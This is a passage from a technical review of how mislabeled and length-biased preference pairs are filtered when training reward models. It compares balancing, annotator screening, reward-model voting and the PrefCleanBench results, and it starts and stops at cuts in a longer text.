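| Random pairing added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

Training on low-confidence pairs weakened the link with length on Stack but barely changed it on WebGPT. It also reduced accuracy in every case and never improved the trained model.

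The published rule for selecting these pairs contains an error. It keeps a pair if its average confidence is below one threshold and above a second, but sets the first threshold lower than the second, so no pair qualifies. If "and" should be "or", the rule keeps the confident pairs at both ends, like an ordinary filter on margin size. However, according to the text, the reported version used low-confidence examples, which also fits the reason for trying it. The paper doesn't give the threshold values.

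An appendix describes a variant that is more clearly like a margin-size filter. The researchers removed the middle of the RLCD data, where confidence was low, and trained on the rest. A plot of each pair's average confidence against its variation during training kept the same shape, and they concluded that the remaining data inherently tended to make the model learn the length correlation. When they removed the easy pairs instead, confidence on the remaining RLCD pairs clustered near zero, as it had on WebGPT. They report no accuracy or win rate for either variant, so these plots are only weak evidence about filtering.

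### Balancing and random pairing

Length balancing makes length useless for predicting the label. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by difference in length, using 10-token bins. If the chosen response is 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200, their method drops 100 of the 300 at random. Suppose 60 of the 300 labels are wrong, compared with 10 of the 200. Balancing lowers the noise rate only from 14% to 12.5%, but a reward model can no longer improve its accuracy by favoring the longer response.

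Balancing can also discard useful information. If longer technical answers are more often correct, it removes correct labels until that advantage disappears. Balancing worked well on Stack, where the trained model gave shorter answers than before and still won 57% of comparisons with the standard model. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model did little better than guessing. Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable, because the test labels also favor longer responses and a model without the length bias can't use length to predict them.

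On RLCD, the correlation with length remained at 0.62 even after balancing. The reward model may have learned to favor another feature, such as detail, that tends to make responses longer, and balancing the lengths doesn't remove that preference.

Random pairing adds comparisons that a reward model can't get right from length alone. It labels a prompt's rejected response as better than the preferred response to some other prompt. For the magnet question, for example, the wrong answer about paper cups would beat a good answer about rolling out of bed, because it at least addresses the question. Preferred responses tend to be longer, so the added pairs slightly favor shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues added 25% more data this way. The reward models became less dependent on length without losing accuracy, although the model trained with them improved only on Stack.

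### Separating length from the reward

Shen and colleagues left the data unchanged and trained a second reward model to absorb the length signal. The main model had 7 billion parameters and the second had 560 million. They gave the second model a higher learning rate, which favors simple patterns, and added random noise to its input to obscure the meaning of the words. They trained the two models together on their combined score, but used only the main model's rewards for reinforcement learning.

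This method changes how strongly each pair pushes the main model during training. Suppose the main model has no preference yet, the second model scores the longer response 2 points higher, and the combined model adds their scores. If annotators chose the longer response, the combined model already gives that label a probability of 88%, so the push on the main model is only 0.12. If they chose the shorter response, the push is 0.88. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs whose labels length doesn't explain.

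On HH-RLHF, ordinary reinforcement learning made the responses of an Alpaca-based model 34% longer, while this method made them 14% longer. Shen and colleagues also had human evaluators compare the two on a small sample, and this method won 57.5% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one reward model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another.

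The second model may also learn more than length. In a test on HH-RLHF, it agreed with annotators on about 67% of pairs, almost as many as the main model. Unless length alone predicts the labels that well, the second model had also learned something about quality, and that left the main model with a weaker training signal for it.

Developers can also correct the scores of an existing reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes two such methods among its baselines. One subtracts 0.001 points per character, so it would cancel the 2-point bonus in the worked example if the longer response had 2,000 extra characters. The other fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it, assuming that the reward is the sum of a quality score and a term that depends only on length.

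A correction that works on average can fail on individual pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested the curve method on AlpacaEval prompts, where it lowered the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, three of four recent reward models now favored shorter responses, and the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, all four favored longer responses more strongly than before. A filter compares responses to the same prompt, so one that uses these corrected scores could still be biased toward shorter or longer responses.

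Recent reward models still tend to score longer responses higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of about 0.27 to 0.47 in four cases. The paper's correction left three of them statistically unchanged and raised the fourth from 0.37 to 0.44. Some of the correlation may be legitimate, because more complete answers are often longer.

*Limite 1B* (2026) explains that DPO's implicit reward adds up a contribution from every token, so the margin itself partly reflects the difference in length between the responses. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of each token by 0.1 on average in both responses. A response of 100 tokens then scores 1 and one of 300 tokens scores 3, which gives a confidence of 0.88 even though the responses differ only in length. *Limite 1B* uses the average per token instead, which makes the margin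 zero in this example.

Normalizing a selection score for length doesn't necessarily improve it. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) found that normalization did not improve the selected data, although its method keeps pairs with small margins instead of large ones. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) argues that existing length controls for DPO either fail to control length well or make the model worse.

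### When the judge prefers longer answers

A filter that favors longer responses may appear to work because the judge favors them too. Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a score based only on how close a response came to a target length. The resulting models beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained with the learned rewards.

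The judges did not choose responses by length alone, however. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although the picked responses were longer than those of the length-trained models. Training for length seems to have also made responses more descriptive. On Stack, though, picking the longest response won 57% of comparisons.

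To reduce this bias, AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate alongside the raw one. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025), the benchmark compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4's, and the length-controlled version agrees best with human votes on the website Chatbot Arena.

Correcting for length can change which training data looks best. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's labels did poorly on AlpacaEval 2. Its responses were about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained on pairs in which the larger model's response was always labeled as better. The paper suggests that the model trained on GPT-4o's labels learned GPT-4o's preference for long responses, and that the length correction then penalized it.

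### Selecting pairs with large margins

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the usual filter with a length-controlled measure, in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*. They labeled each pair by a single criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness, so some labels contradicted the overall preference. The usual filter then kept the pairs whose labels best matched a reward model's scores. It strongly favored pairs in which the chosen response was much longer than the rejected one.

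For comparison, they built a filter with a correction for length. It uses a separate reward model for each criterion and keeps a pair if the models for the other criteria support its label. Both filters kept 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 50% of the HelpSteer pairs. The table gives raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO:

| Model and data | Random subset | Ordinary filter | Corrected filter |
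|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 14.7%, 19.6% | 19.6%, 23.3% | 21.0%, 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 9.4%, 16.0% | 12.0%, 18.1% | 13.8%, 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer | 5.5%, 8.5% | 6.6%, 10.5% | 7.6%, 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer | 6.4%, 10.7% | 6.6%, 11.0% | 8.3%, 13.0% |

The ordinary filter beat random selection on both measures in all four cases, so its advantage can't come only from longer responses. But the data mainly contained conflicts between criteria, and the filter may have improved the model by removing those while leaving length errors in place.

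Other studies of large margins also find gains after controlling for length. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), the best results usually came from pairs whose chosen response scored two standard deviations above the average reward and whose rejected response scored two below it. Pairs with small margins did poorly. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025), Huang, Wu and colleagues also found that selecting the 40% of pairs with the largest reward-model margins helped.

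Huang, Wu and colleagues also compared 10,000 large-margin pairs with 10,000 ordinary ones as additional training data, using two models and two training methods. Relative to the ordinary pairs, the large-margin pairs changed the raw win rate by −0.9 to +7.1 points and the length-controlled rate by −2.7 to +5.4 points. In three of the four cases, the change in the raw rate was more favorable by slightly under two points. Longer responses could explain this difference, but the large-margin pairs also came from rewritten prompts. The reward model also supplied the labels, so it could not be used to detect its own errors.

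The extra length in selected data may be modest. In *PIKA* (2025), a dataset labeled by a reward model, the chosen responses were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones on average. The longest of five candidates won for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This suggests a mild preference for length, but the average is of little use for judging pairs that differ greatly in length, where the bias matters most.

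### Correcting the scorer before filtering

In the worked example, without the 2-point bonus for the longer response, the scorer rates the shorter one 0.5 points higher. A filter based on label agreement then removes the incorrect label. The corrected filter's better results in the table are consistent with this, but that filter also used a separate reward model for each criterion.

A more direct comparison tests the same filter with and without its length correction. With Llama and 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs, the corrected filter's win rate against a baseline exceeded its loss rate by 24 percentage points, compared with 19 points for the uncorrected filter. With 50% of the pairs, the uncorrected filter had the larger margin, at 27 points compared with 22. The corrected filter stayed ahead on the length-controlled measure, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspect that the judge in these comparisons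 rewarded longer responses.

The correction combines more balanced sampling with a penalty on length. For Qwen on UltraFeedback, the penalty raised the raw win rate from 11.7% to 13.8% at its best setting. But the method subtracts the same penalty both during training and when it scores pairs for the filter. A reward model that fits its training labels perfectly would raise its scores for long responses until the penalty canceled out. The single epoch of training may have been too short for this. Balanced sampling doesn't have this weakness, because it changes how often the longer response wins in the training data.

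## Does it help to filter out annotators instead of pairs?

Dropping unreliable annotators can remove errors made by a careless few, but not a bias that most annotators share. If the filter measures agreement with the majority, it may drop the people who lack the bias. The two main studies of such filters examined how filtering changes the labels, and neither trained a model on the filtered data.

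### How to score an annotator

An annotator filter scores each person and discards all labels from the lowest scorers. The score can measure self-consistency (how often someone makes the same choice when a pair is repeated), agreement with other annotators, or accuracy on known items (test pairs with an answer fixed in advance).

Suppose five annotators each label a fifth of the pairs. Four of them mislabel 15% of their pairs, while the fifth picks at random and mislabels 50%. The noise rate is 22%, and dropping the fifth annotator lowers it to 15%. This keeps 55% of the wrong labels and 87% of the right ones. It removes some random flips, which a filter on margin size can't detect, but only because one annotator made so many of the errors. If all five mislabeled 22% of their pairs, dropping any of them would shrink the dataset without lowering the noise rate.

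Self-consistency depends on the pairs as well as the person. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry odds and favors one response 95 to 5 makes the same choice twice 90.5% of the time. At 60 to 40, this falls to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But people may repeat their choices more reliably than these odds imply. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows mathematically that if they do, self-consistency can identify careless annotators better than comparison with an expert can, especially on evenly split pairs, where two careful people often disagree. This result assumes that careless annotators label some pairs at random, so it doesn't cover people who are consistently biased.

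Any score of an annotator's reliability needs enough labels from that annotator. Huang and colleagues estimated the reliability of annotators in MultiPref, a preference dataset, and got an average of 0.646. Some annotators scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labeled too few samples for a stable estimate. A fixed cutoff would drop them whether or not they were careless.

### Five annotators on one pair

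A user asks for an opinion on a business plan that leaves out rent. The better response points out the missing rent, and the other praises the plan. Three of the five annotators like flattery, one judges the content and one picks at random. Assume the three who like flattery always choose alike, and the one who judges the content disagrees with them on 20% of all pairs.

| Annotator | First choice | Choice on repeat | Average agreement with the others, all pairs |
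|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (like flattery) | Flattering | Flattering | 82.5% |
| 4 (judges the content) | Frank | Frank | 72.5% |
| 5 (picks at random) | Flattering | Frank | 50% |

The vote is 4–1 for the wrong response. A filter on self-consistency drops annotator 5, which leaves a wrong majority of 3–1. A filter on agreement also drops annotator 5 first. If it drops a second annotator, it drops annotator 4, who cast the only correct vote, and the wrong label becomes unanimous. The agreement score measures annotators against biased labels, so it reproduces the bias, as a reward model trained on those labels would.

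The same filter works if only a minority of annotators have the bias. Suppose one annotator likes flattery and four judge the content. The biased annotator agrees with the other annotators 80% of the time on average, while each of the four averages 95%, so the filter removes the biased one.

Items with known answers can catch a bias that most annotators share, but only if they test for it. The first four annotators would all pass a simple factual question. A test pair that sets flattery against an honest answer would catch the first three, provided that whoever chose the correct answer didn't also prefer flattery.

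In practice, items with known answers mostly test attention. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset whose creators removed more than 350 annotators for failing several checks. During training, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, and the creators removed anyone who failed two. Later, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices in writing, and the creators removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted them in or seemed to have used AI. Such checks catch carelessness without penalizing unusual opinions. Their effect on the trained model is harder to judge, because the link between annotation quality and model performance is unclear (*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, 2025).

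### What spam filters remove

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two datasets, neither of which contains preference pairs. Both include known spammers, meaning annotators whom earlier researchers had excluded after quality checks. One is DICES-350, in which 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated 350 items for safety on a 3-point scale. The other is a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, in which 207 respondents, including 40 spammers, answered 16 questions about their work on a 7-point scale. Of the 22 datasets Fleisig and colleagues considered, only these two were available with the necessary records.

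The researchers ranked annotators separately by Cohen's kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE, and removed increasing numbers of the lowest scorers in each ranking. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with other annotators beyond chance. CrowdTruth also measures agreement but penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous items. MACE models each label as either the correct answer or a product of the annotator's spamming habits.

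The error is the absolute difference between an item's average rating among the remaining annotators and its average among the true non-spammers, averaged over all items. Every filter eventually increased this error. On the survey, the error changed little while the filters removed fewer than 5% of annotators, then grew. The range of opinions in the data usually narrowed too, most of all with CrowdTruth, because the filters were removing genuine annotators who disagreed.

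The filters were also poor at finding spammers. Only 15% of the DICES annotators are spammers, so removing nobody classifies 85% of annotators correctly. The same baseline is 81% for the survey respondents. No filter beat the baseline on the survey, but kappa and MACE beat it on DICES. They did best when they removed 2 to 4% of annotators, which is at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers remained.

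Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Repeating an answer can produce a high agreement score. Suppose 70% of annotators answer "no" to each question. Two genuine annotators then agree 58% of the time on average, but a spammer who always answers "no" agrees with genuine annotators 70% of the time. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers who answered at random, all three filters worked fairly well. With spammers who always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth did no better than removing nobody. MACE identified all of them on DICES but failed on the survey.

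Annotators who always click the left response may be easier to detect in preference data. If the order of the responses is random, they agree with other annotators only about half the time, just like someone who picks at random. Annotators who always choose the longer response are harder to detect, because that rule matched most labels in the datasets Singhal and colleagues examined.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

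Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions within each person's ratings. They used two datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people rate chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which they rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. They counted two ratings by the same person as inconsistent if the content was nearly the same but the scores differed by at least 15 points.

In PluriHarms, 36% of such comparisons were inconsistent. The figure for PRISM is unclear, since the main text gives 20% and an appendix gives 55% for the same similarity threshold. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

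Some contradictions cancel out across annotators. PluriHarms has two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app, and 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart, yet the average scores were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. The averages were further apart for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, at 79.6 and 64.7. More ratings would not close that gap, although it may partly reflect a real difference between the requests, which a single researcher had judged equivalent.

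To study the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. This measures how widely someone's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, not whether they would rate the same prompt the same way twice. Suppose one annotator gives 90 to all five prompts about self-harm, while another gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in order of severity. The second annotator counts as less consistent on that theme but may be more discerning. Their average rating is also lower.

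The abstract reports that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points and changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Both figures need correcting or qualifying:

- The 13.19 points are the gap between the more consistent and the less consistent half of the annotators, with the more consistent half rating prompts as more harmful. Dropping the other half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points if both halves rated equally many prompts.
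- The paper doesn't show how it arrived at 18.6%. In its simulation, five randomly drawn annotators voted on each prompt, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from everyone, the label changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Together, these 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If that is where the figure comes from, removing the inconsistent half changed about 11% of the labels.

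There was also no comparison with a random half of the annotators, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

The gap between the halves suggests that the removed ratings weren't random noise around the same average. This is uncertain, because random clicks on a 100-point scale average 50 and would lower a group's average if its careful members average more than that. The gap also doesn't show which half was right, since the less consistent annotators may have been careless, more tolerant, or better at telling mild prompts from severe ones.

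The annotators may also have used the scale differently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, explain that one annotator may score everything between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100, so averages across people can mislead. Choosing between two responses avoids this problem, so the 13-point gap may not apply to preference pairs.

Developers can't easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each person 5 to 8% of their items twice, which should give 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They leave open whether filtering annotators based on the results would improve a reward model.

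### Is disagreement an error?

Filtering by annotator agreement treats dissent as a mistake. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a preference dataset covering several media, dropped 15% of its samples because the annotators reached no consensus. This makes sense if each pair has one right answer and the annotators are trying to find it.

Barbara Plank takes the opposite position in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022). She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. She argues that people usually give their best judgment, and that labels differ because items are ambiguous, annotators are unsure or several answers are correct. On this view, a developer should keep each person's labels and remove people only for signs of carelessness.

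Filtering out annotators instead of pairs affects what a reward model learns. If annotators split 70 to 30 on how to answer a political question and a filter drops the 30%, a model trained on the remaining votes learns to predict the majority's preference with certainty, even though opinion was divided.

*PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the harm-rating dataset, supports keeping the variation. Predictions tailored to individual annotators were much more accurate than predictions of a consensus. Some of that advantage may come from learning how each person uses the scale, and all the annotators lived in the United States. Still, the lenient ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues associate with unstable judgment could reflect different values.

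Both positions can be right about different labels in the same dataset. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tested this on a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explained their labels and later judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, started at 0.35. It rose to 0.50 without the labels that annotators rejected when reviewing their own work, and to 0.69 after peer review. Much of the apparent variation therefore came from errors that annotators could recognize themselves. The rise after peer review is weaker evidence of error, since peers can also reject a legitimate minority view.

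### Changes during a session

An annotator may also judge differently as a session goes on. Suppose someone mislabels 10% of the first 60 pairs and 30% of the last 40. The overall error rate is 18%, and a filter that gives each person one score must keep or drop all 100 labels. Dropping only the last 40 would leave an error rate of 10%.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes one such change, in which prolonged strain makes annotators favor responses that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper, dated September 2026, sets out a hypothesis and ways to test it but reports no measurements. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material. The planned pilot study would compare outputs from three versions of a language model, so it couldn't show whether any annotator's judgment changed.

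The hypothesis predicts that preferences drift within sessions even after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes to the instructions. Testing this directly would require timestamps and annotator identities. Showing annotators the same pair early and late in a session could reveal the drift. If they saw it twice late in the session, their answers might agree because they were equally strained both times. Agreement between annotators doesn't rule out drift either, because people who work under the same conditions may drift in the same direction.

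## What does filtering achieve on real datasets, where the noise is mixed?

Real datasets contain random flips, close-call errors and shared biases in unknown proportions. In the main benchmark of cleaning methods, the most successful filter removed a pair if most of six outside reward models contradicted its label. It clearly improved models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but made little difference on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Other filters gave mixed results, and several made the trained model worse.

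### Sorting pairs with ten reward models

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different random order. They calculated each pair's label agreement under every model, then took the mean and standard deviation of the ten values.

Pairs fall into three groups according to their mean: strong preferences, ambiguous preferences and incorrect labels. In one pair with a strong preference, a user asks for a singer's home address, the chosen response refuses, and the rejected one supplies an address. The mean for that pair is 9.16. In an ambiguous pair, with a mean of 0.003, a user wants help with a running routine and both responses only ask a question back. A pair about studying for a test has a mean of −5.86, and the researchers count its label as incorrect. About a quarter of all pairs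 had a negative mean, even though the models had trained on those labels.

The standard deviation across models was highest at both ends of the range. The models' margins for these pairs were consistently large but varied in size, so the standard deviation doesn't separate wrong labels from clearly right ones.

To check the sorting, Wang, Zheng and colleagues ranked held-out pairs by their mean, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the highest group and 16.4% in the lowest, so it judged most labels in the lowest group wrong. Near zero, it agreed with 54.4%, little better than chance.

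They also divided the training data into tenths by mean and trained a new reward model on each:

- The two lowest tenths produced models that did worse than guessing on held-out labels.
- The next two produced models that were right about half of the time.
- The other six produced much better models. The highest tenth was not the best of them, apparently because its pairs were so easy that the model learned superficial patterns.

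The below-chance results are weaker evidence of wrong labels than they appear, and weaker than the GPT-4 check. The ten models gave these pairs low scores because their labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, which most held-out labels follow. A model trained only on these pairs would therefore do badly on held-out data even if some of their labels were right. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths improved accuracy, but this was almost inevitable, because reversing every training label reverses the learned ranking. A model that ranked 40% of pairs correctly would then rank about 60% correctly.

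On the full dataset, reversing or softening suspect labels made reinforcement learning more stable. GPT-4 judged the resulting language models clearly better on 100 prompts that invited harmful answers, and better by a smaller margin on 100 ordinary requests. None of these runs simply dropped the suspect pairs.

### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li compared removal and reversal in their benchmark, PrefCleanBench. They cleaned each dataset with one method, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO for one epoch. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained model's responses. GPT-4o also compared the model's responses to 200 test prompts with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data.

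Four of the methods' criteria judge which response is better or how the two differ:

- **GPT-4o** marks a label as suspect if it grades the rejected response higher.
- **The reward gap** is the mean label agreement under eight reward models. A fixed share of pairs with the lowest values is suspect.
- **Voting** makes a label suspect if at least four of six public reward models contradict it (majority) or if all six do (unanimous).
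- **The difficulty gap** compares how much the prompt helps a language model predict each response. The pairs with the smallest difference between chosen and rejected are suspect.

Three further methods ignore the rejected response. One scores the difficulty of the chosen response alone. The other two look only at the prompts and keep the 6,000 with the most topic tags or the most varied ones. These are the average rewards:

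| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o, reverse | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, reverse | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
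| Unanimous vote, reverse | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote, reverse | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
| Difficulty gap, reverse | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |
| Difficulty of chosen response | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| Most tags per prompt | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
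| Most varied prompts | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |

Removal by majority vote gave the highest reward on all four datasets and was the only method that did better than no cleaning on every one. Of the 52 results for cleaned data, 30 were lower than the result for the same dataset without cleaning.

### Why a majority vote works better than one scorer

Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and each reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, independently of the annotators and of the other models. The rules then compare as follows:

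| Rule for removing a pair | Wrong labels removed | Right labels removed | Noise rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model contradicts the label | 75% | 25% | 7.7% |
| At least four of six do | 83% | 4% | 4.2% |
| All six do | 18% | 0.02% | 17.1% |

The majority rule mainly protects correct labels from removal, because four models seldom make the same mistake by chance. Requiring a unanimous vote hardly ever removes a correct label, but it also leaves most of the wrong ones in the data.

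Real reward models make the same mistakes. Three of the six models in the committee are built on Gemma-2-27B, so the committee gives less protection than you would expect from the table. If all six made identical mistakes, a vote would be no better than a single model. The eight models used to compute the reward gap are even more alike, since they differ only in their random seeds and were trained on the labels they are used to check.

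Yeh and Li offer another explanation for the committee's success. They found that when GPT-4o and the majority vote disagreed on a pair, the two responses were usually of similar quality. When both are harmful, they argue, GPT-4o has to pick one and keeps the pair about half of the time, whereas the six models give mixed votes and are more likely to remove it. But a 3–3 vote keeps the pair, so if the six models guessed independently, the majority rule would remove only 34% of such pairs, fewer than GPT-4o does. The explanation works only if the six models tend to vote against the same labels.

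### Removing labels or reversing them

Five criteria come in both a removal and a reversal version, which gives 20 direct comparisons. Removal had the higher average reward in 16 of them. Reversal beat no cleaning in only three, one of them by 0.005 points.

Reversal corrects a pair only if one response is clearly better and the annotator picked the other. When Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged, they found many poor prompts, such as plain greetings, vague questions and a request for product descriptions that included no product data. The responses to these prompts were often generic or made up. Reversing the label on such a pair teaches the model to prefer one poor response over another, while removing the pair discards both. Some flagged labels were correct, so reversing them added errors.

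The training procedure makes reversing labels even riskier, because the model learns to imitate the chosen responses before DPO. Reversing a label makes it imitate the response that annotators rejected.

The size of the gap between removal and reversal suggests what kind of labels the filter flagged. In the example with independent voters, about 85% of the flagged labels are wrong, and reversing them would leave a noise rate of 6.4%, not much above the 4.2% after removal. On Anthropic-HH, the two versions of the majority vote scored similarly, at 7.287 and 7.010, as one would expect if most flagged labels there were simple mistakes. On HelpSteer2, removal scored 6.834 but reversal scored only 5.458, well below the score with no cleaning. This is consistent with the poor prompts that the researchers found.

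### How much to remove

For the reward gap, Yeh and Li tested four removal shares. The average rewards were:

| Share removed | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| 10% | 6.143 | 3.992 | 5.998 | 5.657 |
| 20% | 5.931 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| 30% | 6.333 | 3.842 | 5.884 | 6.401 |
| 40% | 6.057 | 3.731 | 5.870 | 6.544 |

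They conclude that the best share to filter out is between 20 and 30%, roughly the noise rate in Anthropic-HH. The rewards don't support this as a general rule. Only six of the 16 filtered runs beat no cleaning. Averaged over the four shares, the filter did worse than no cleaning on every dataset except Anthropic-HH.

On UltraFeedback, the reward fell each time more pairs were removed. If about 6% of its labels are wrong, as the Cleanlab estimate suggests, removing 20% of the pairs discards at least 14 correct labels for every six wrong ones. A majority vote doesn't remove a fixed share of pairs, so it can remove fewer from a cleaner dataset. This may partly explain why it did better on UltraFeedback, although the benchmark doesn't report how many pairs the vote removed.

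### Other algorithms and base models

Yeh and Li repeated the majority-vote removal with seven training algorithms besides DPO. Across all eight, removal raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases. In the other two, the reward fell from 6.920 to 4.305 with CPO on HelpSteer2, and from 3.826 to 3.369 with KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The filter also helped robust DPO, which already corrects for random flips, raising its reward on Anthropic-HH from 4.240 to 5.390. Either the correction did not remove all the harm from flips, or the filter removed other kinds of poor data.

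The dataset mattered more than the base model. Across five models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the majority vote changed the average reward by:

| Base model | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | +1.29 | +0.14 | +2.16 | +0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.09 | +0.11 | +2.65 | −0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.42 | −0.05 | +1.43 | 0.00 |
| phi-2 | +0.66 | −0.07 | +1.63 | −0.31 |
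| Llama3.2-1B | +1.42 | +0.05 | +2.71 | −0.12 |

The large gains on Anthropic-HH fit the high estimates of its noise rate. The gains on PKU-SafeRLHF were even larger, although Cleanlab flagged only 1.4% of its labels. Cleanlab may have missed consistent labeling errors, or the filter may have improved the data in some other way.

### How far to trust the benchmark

Yeh and Li acknowledge that the benchmark has no verified labels. It measures whether the trained model improved, so nobody knows how many of the removed labels were wrong.

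The reward-gap rows in the main table show the best of four removal shares, while training without cleaning had only one run. The best share was picked using the same results the table reports, by highest win-tie rate for UltraFeedback and by highest reward for PKU-SafeRLHF.

The win-tie rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o rates the model trained on cleaned data at least as high as the model trained without cleaning. It makes every method look better than it is, because ties count as successes. If 30% of comparisons are ties, two equally good models both score 65%. The rate was above 50% in 45 of the 52 results, although average reward fell in 30 of them. On UltraFeedback, for example, removal by reward gap had a win-tie rate of 68% but a lower average reward than no cleaning.

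The judges may also favor the same responses as the voters. A filter that keeps pairs on which public reward models agree with the labels will tend to produce responses that another public reward model scores highly, whether or not the removed labels were wrong. Yeh and Li checked the rewards with two more reward models, but one of them has the same developer and method as one of the six voters. That model scored the majority vote slightly below no cleaning on UltraFeedback, at 0.560 against 0.563. GPT-4o ranked the vote first only on HelpSteer2. On Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, it preferred the method that keeps the prompts with the most tags. GPT-4o also has its own biases, including a preference for longer answers, which is common among such judges.

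Some results are hard to explain by data quality. The majority vote removes every pair that the unanimous vote removes, plus others. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the unanimous pairs lowered the reward by 3 points, and removing the others as well raised it by 5. The two extra reward models also gave the unanimous version low scores, so the problem probably lies in the training run. On HelpSteer2, every average reward for Llama3-8B with DPO lies either between 5.2 and 5.9 or between 6.4 and 6.9. Gradual changes in label quality are unlikely to produce two separate clusters, but an unreported difference between runs could. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of a difference is due to chance. The gains on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF are more credible than the rest because they appeared with all five base models.

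### Which errors did the filters remove?

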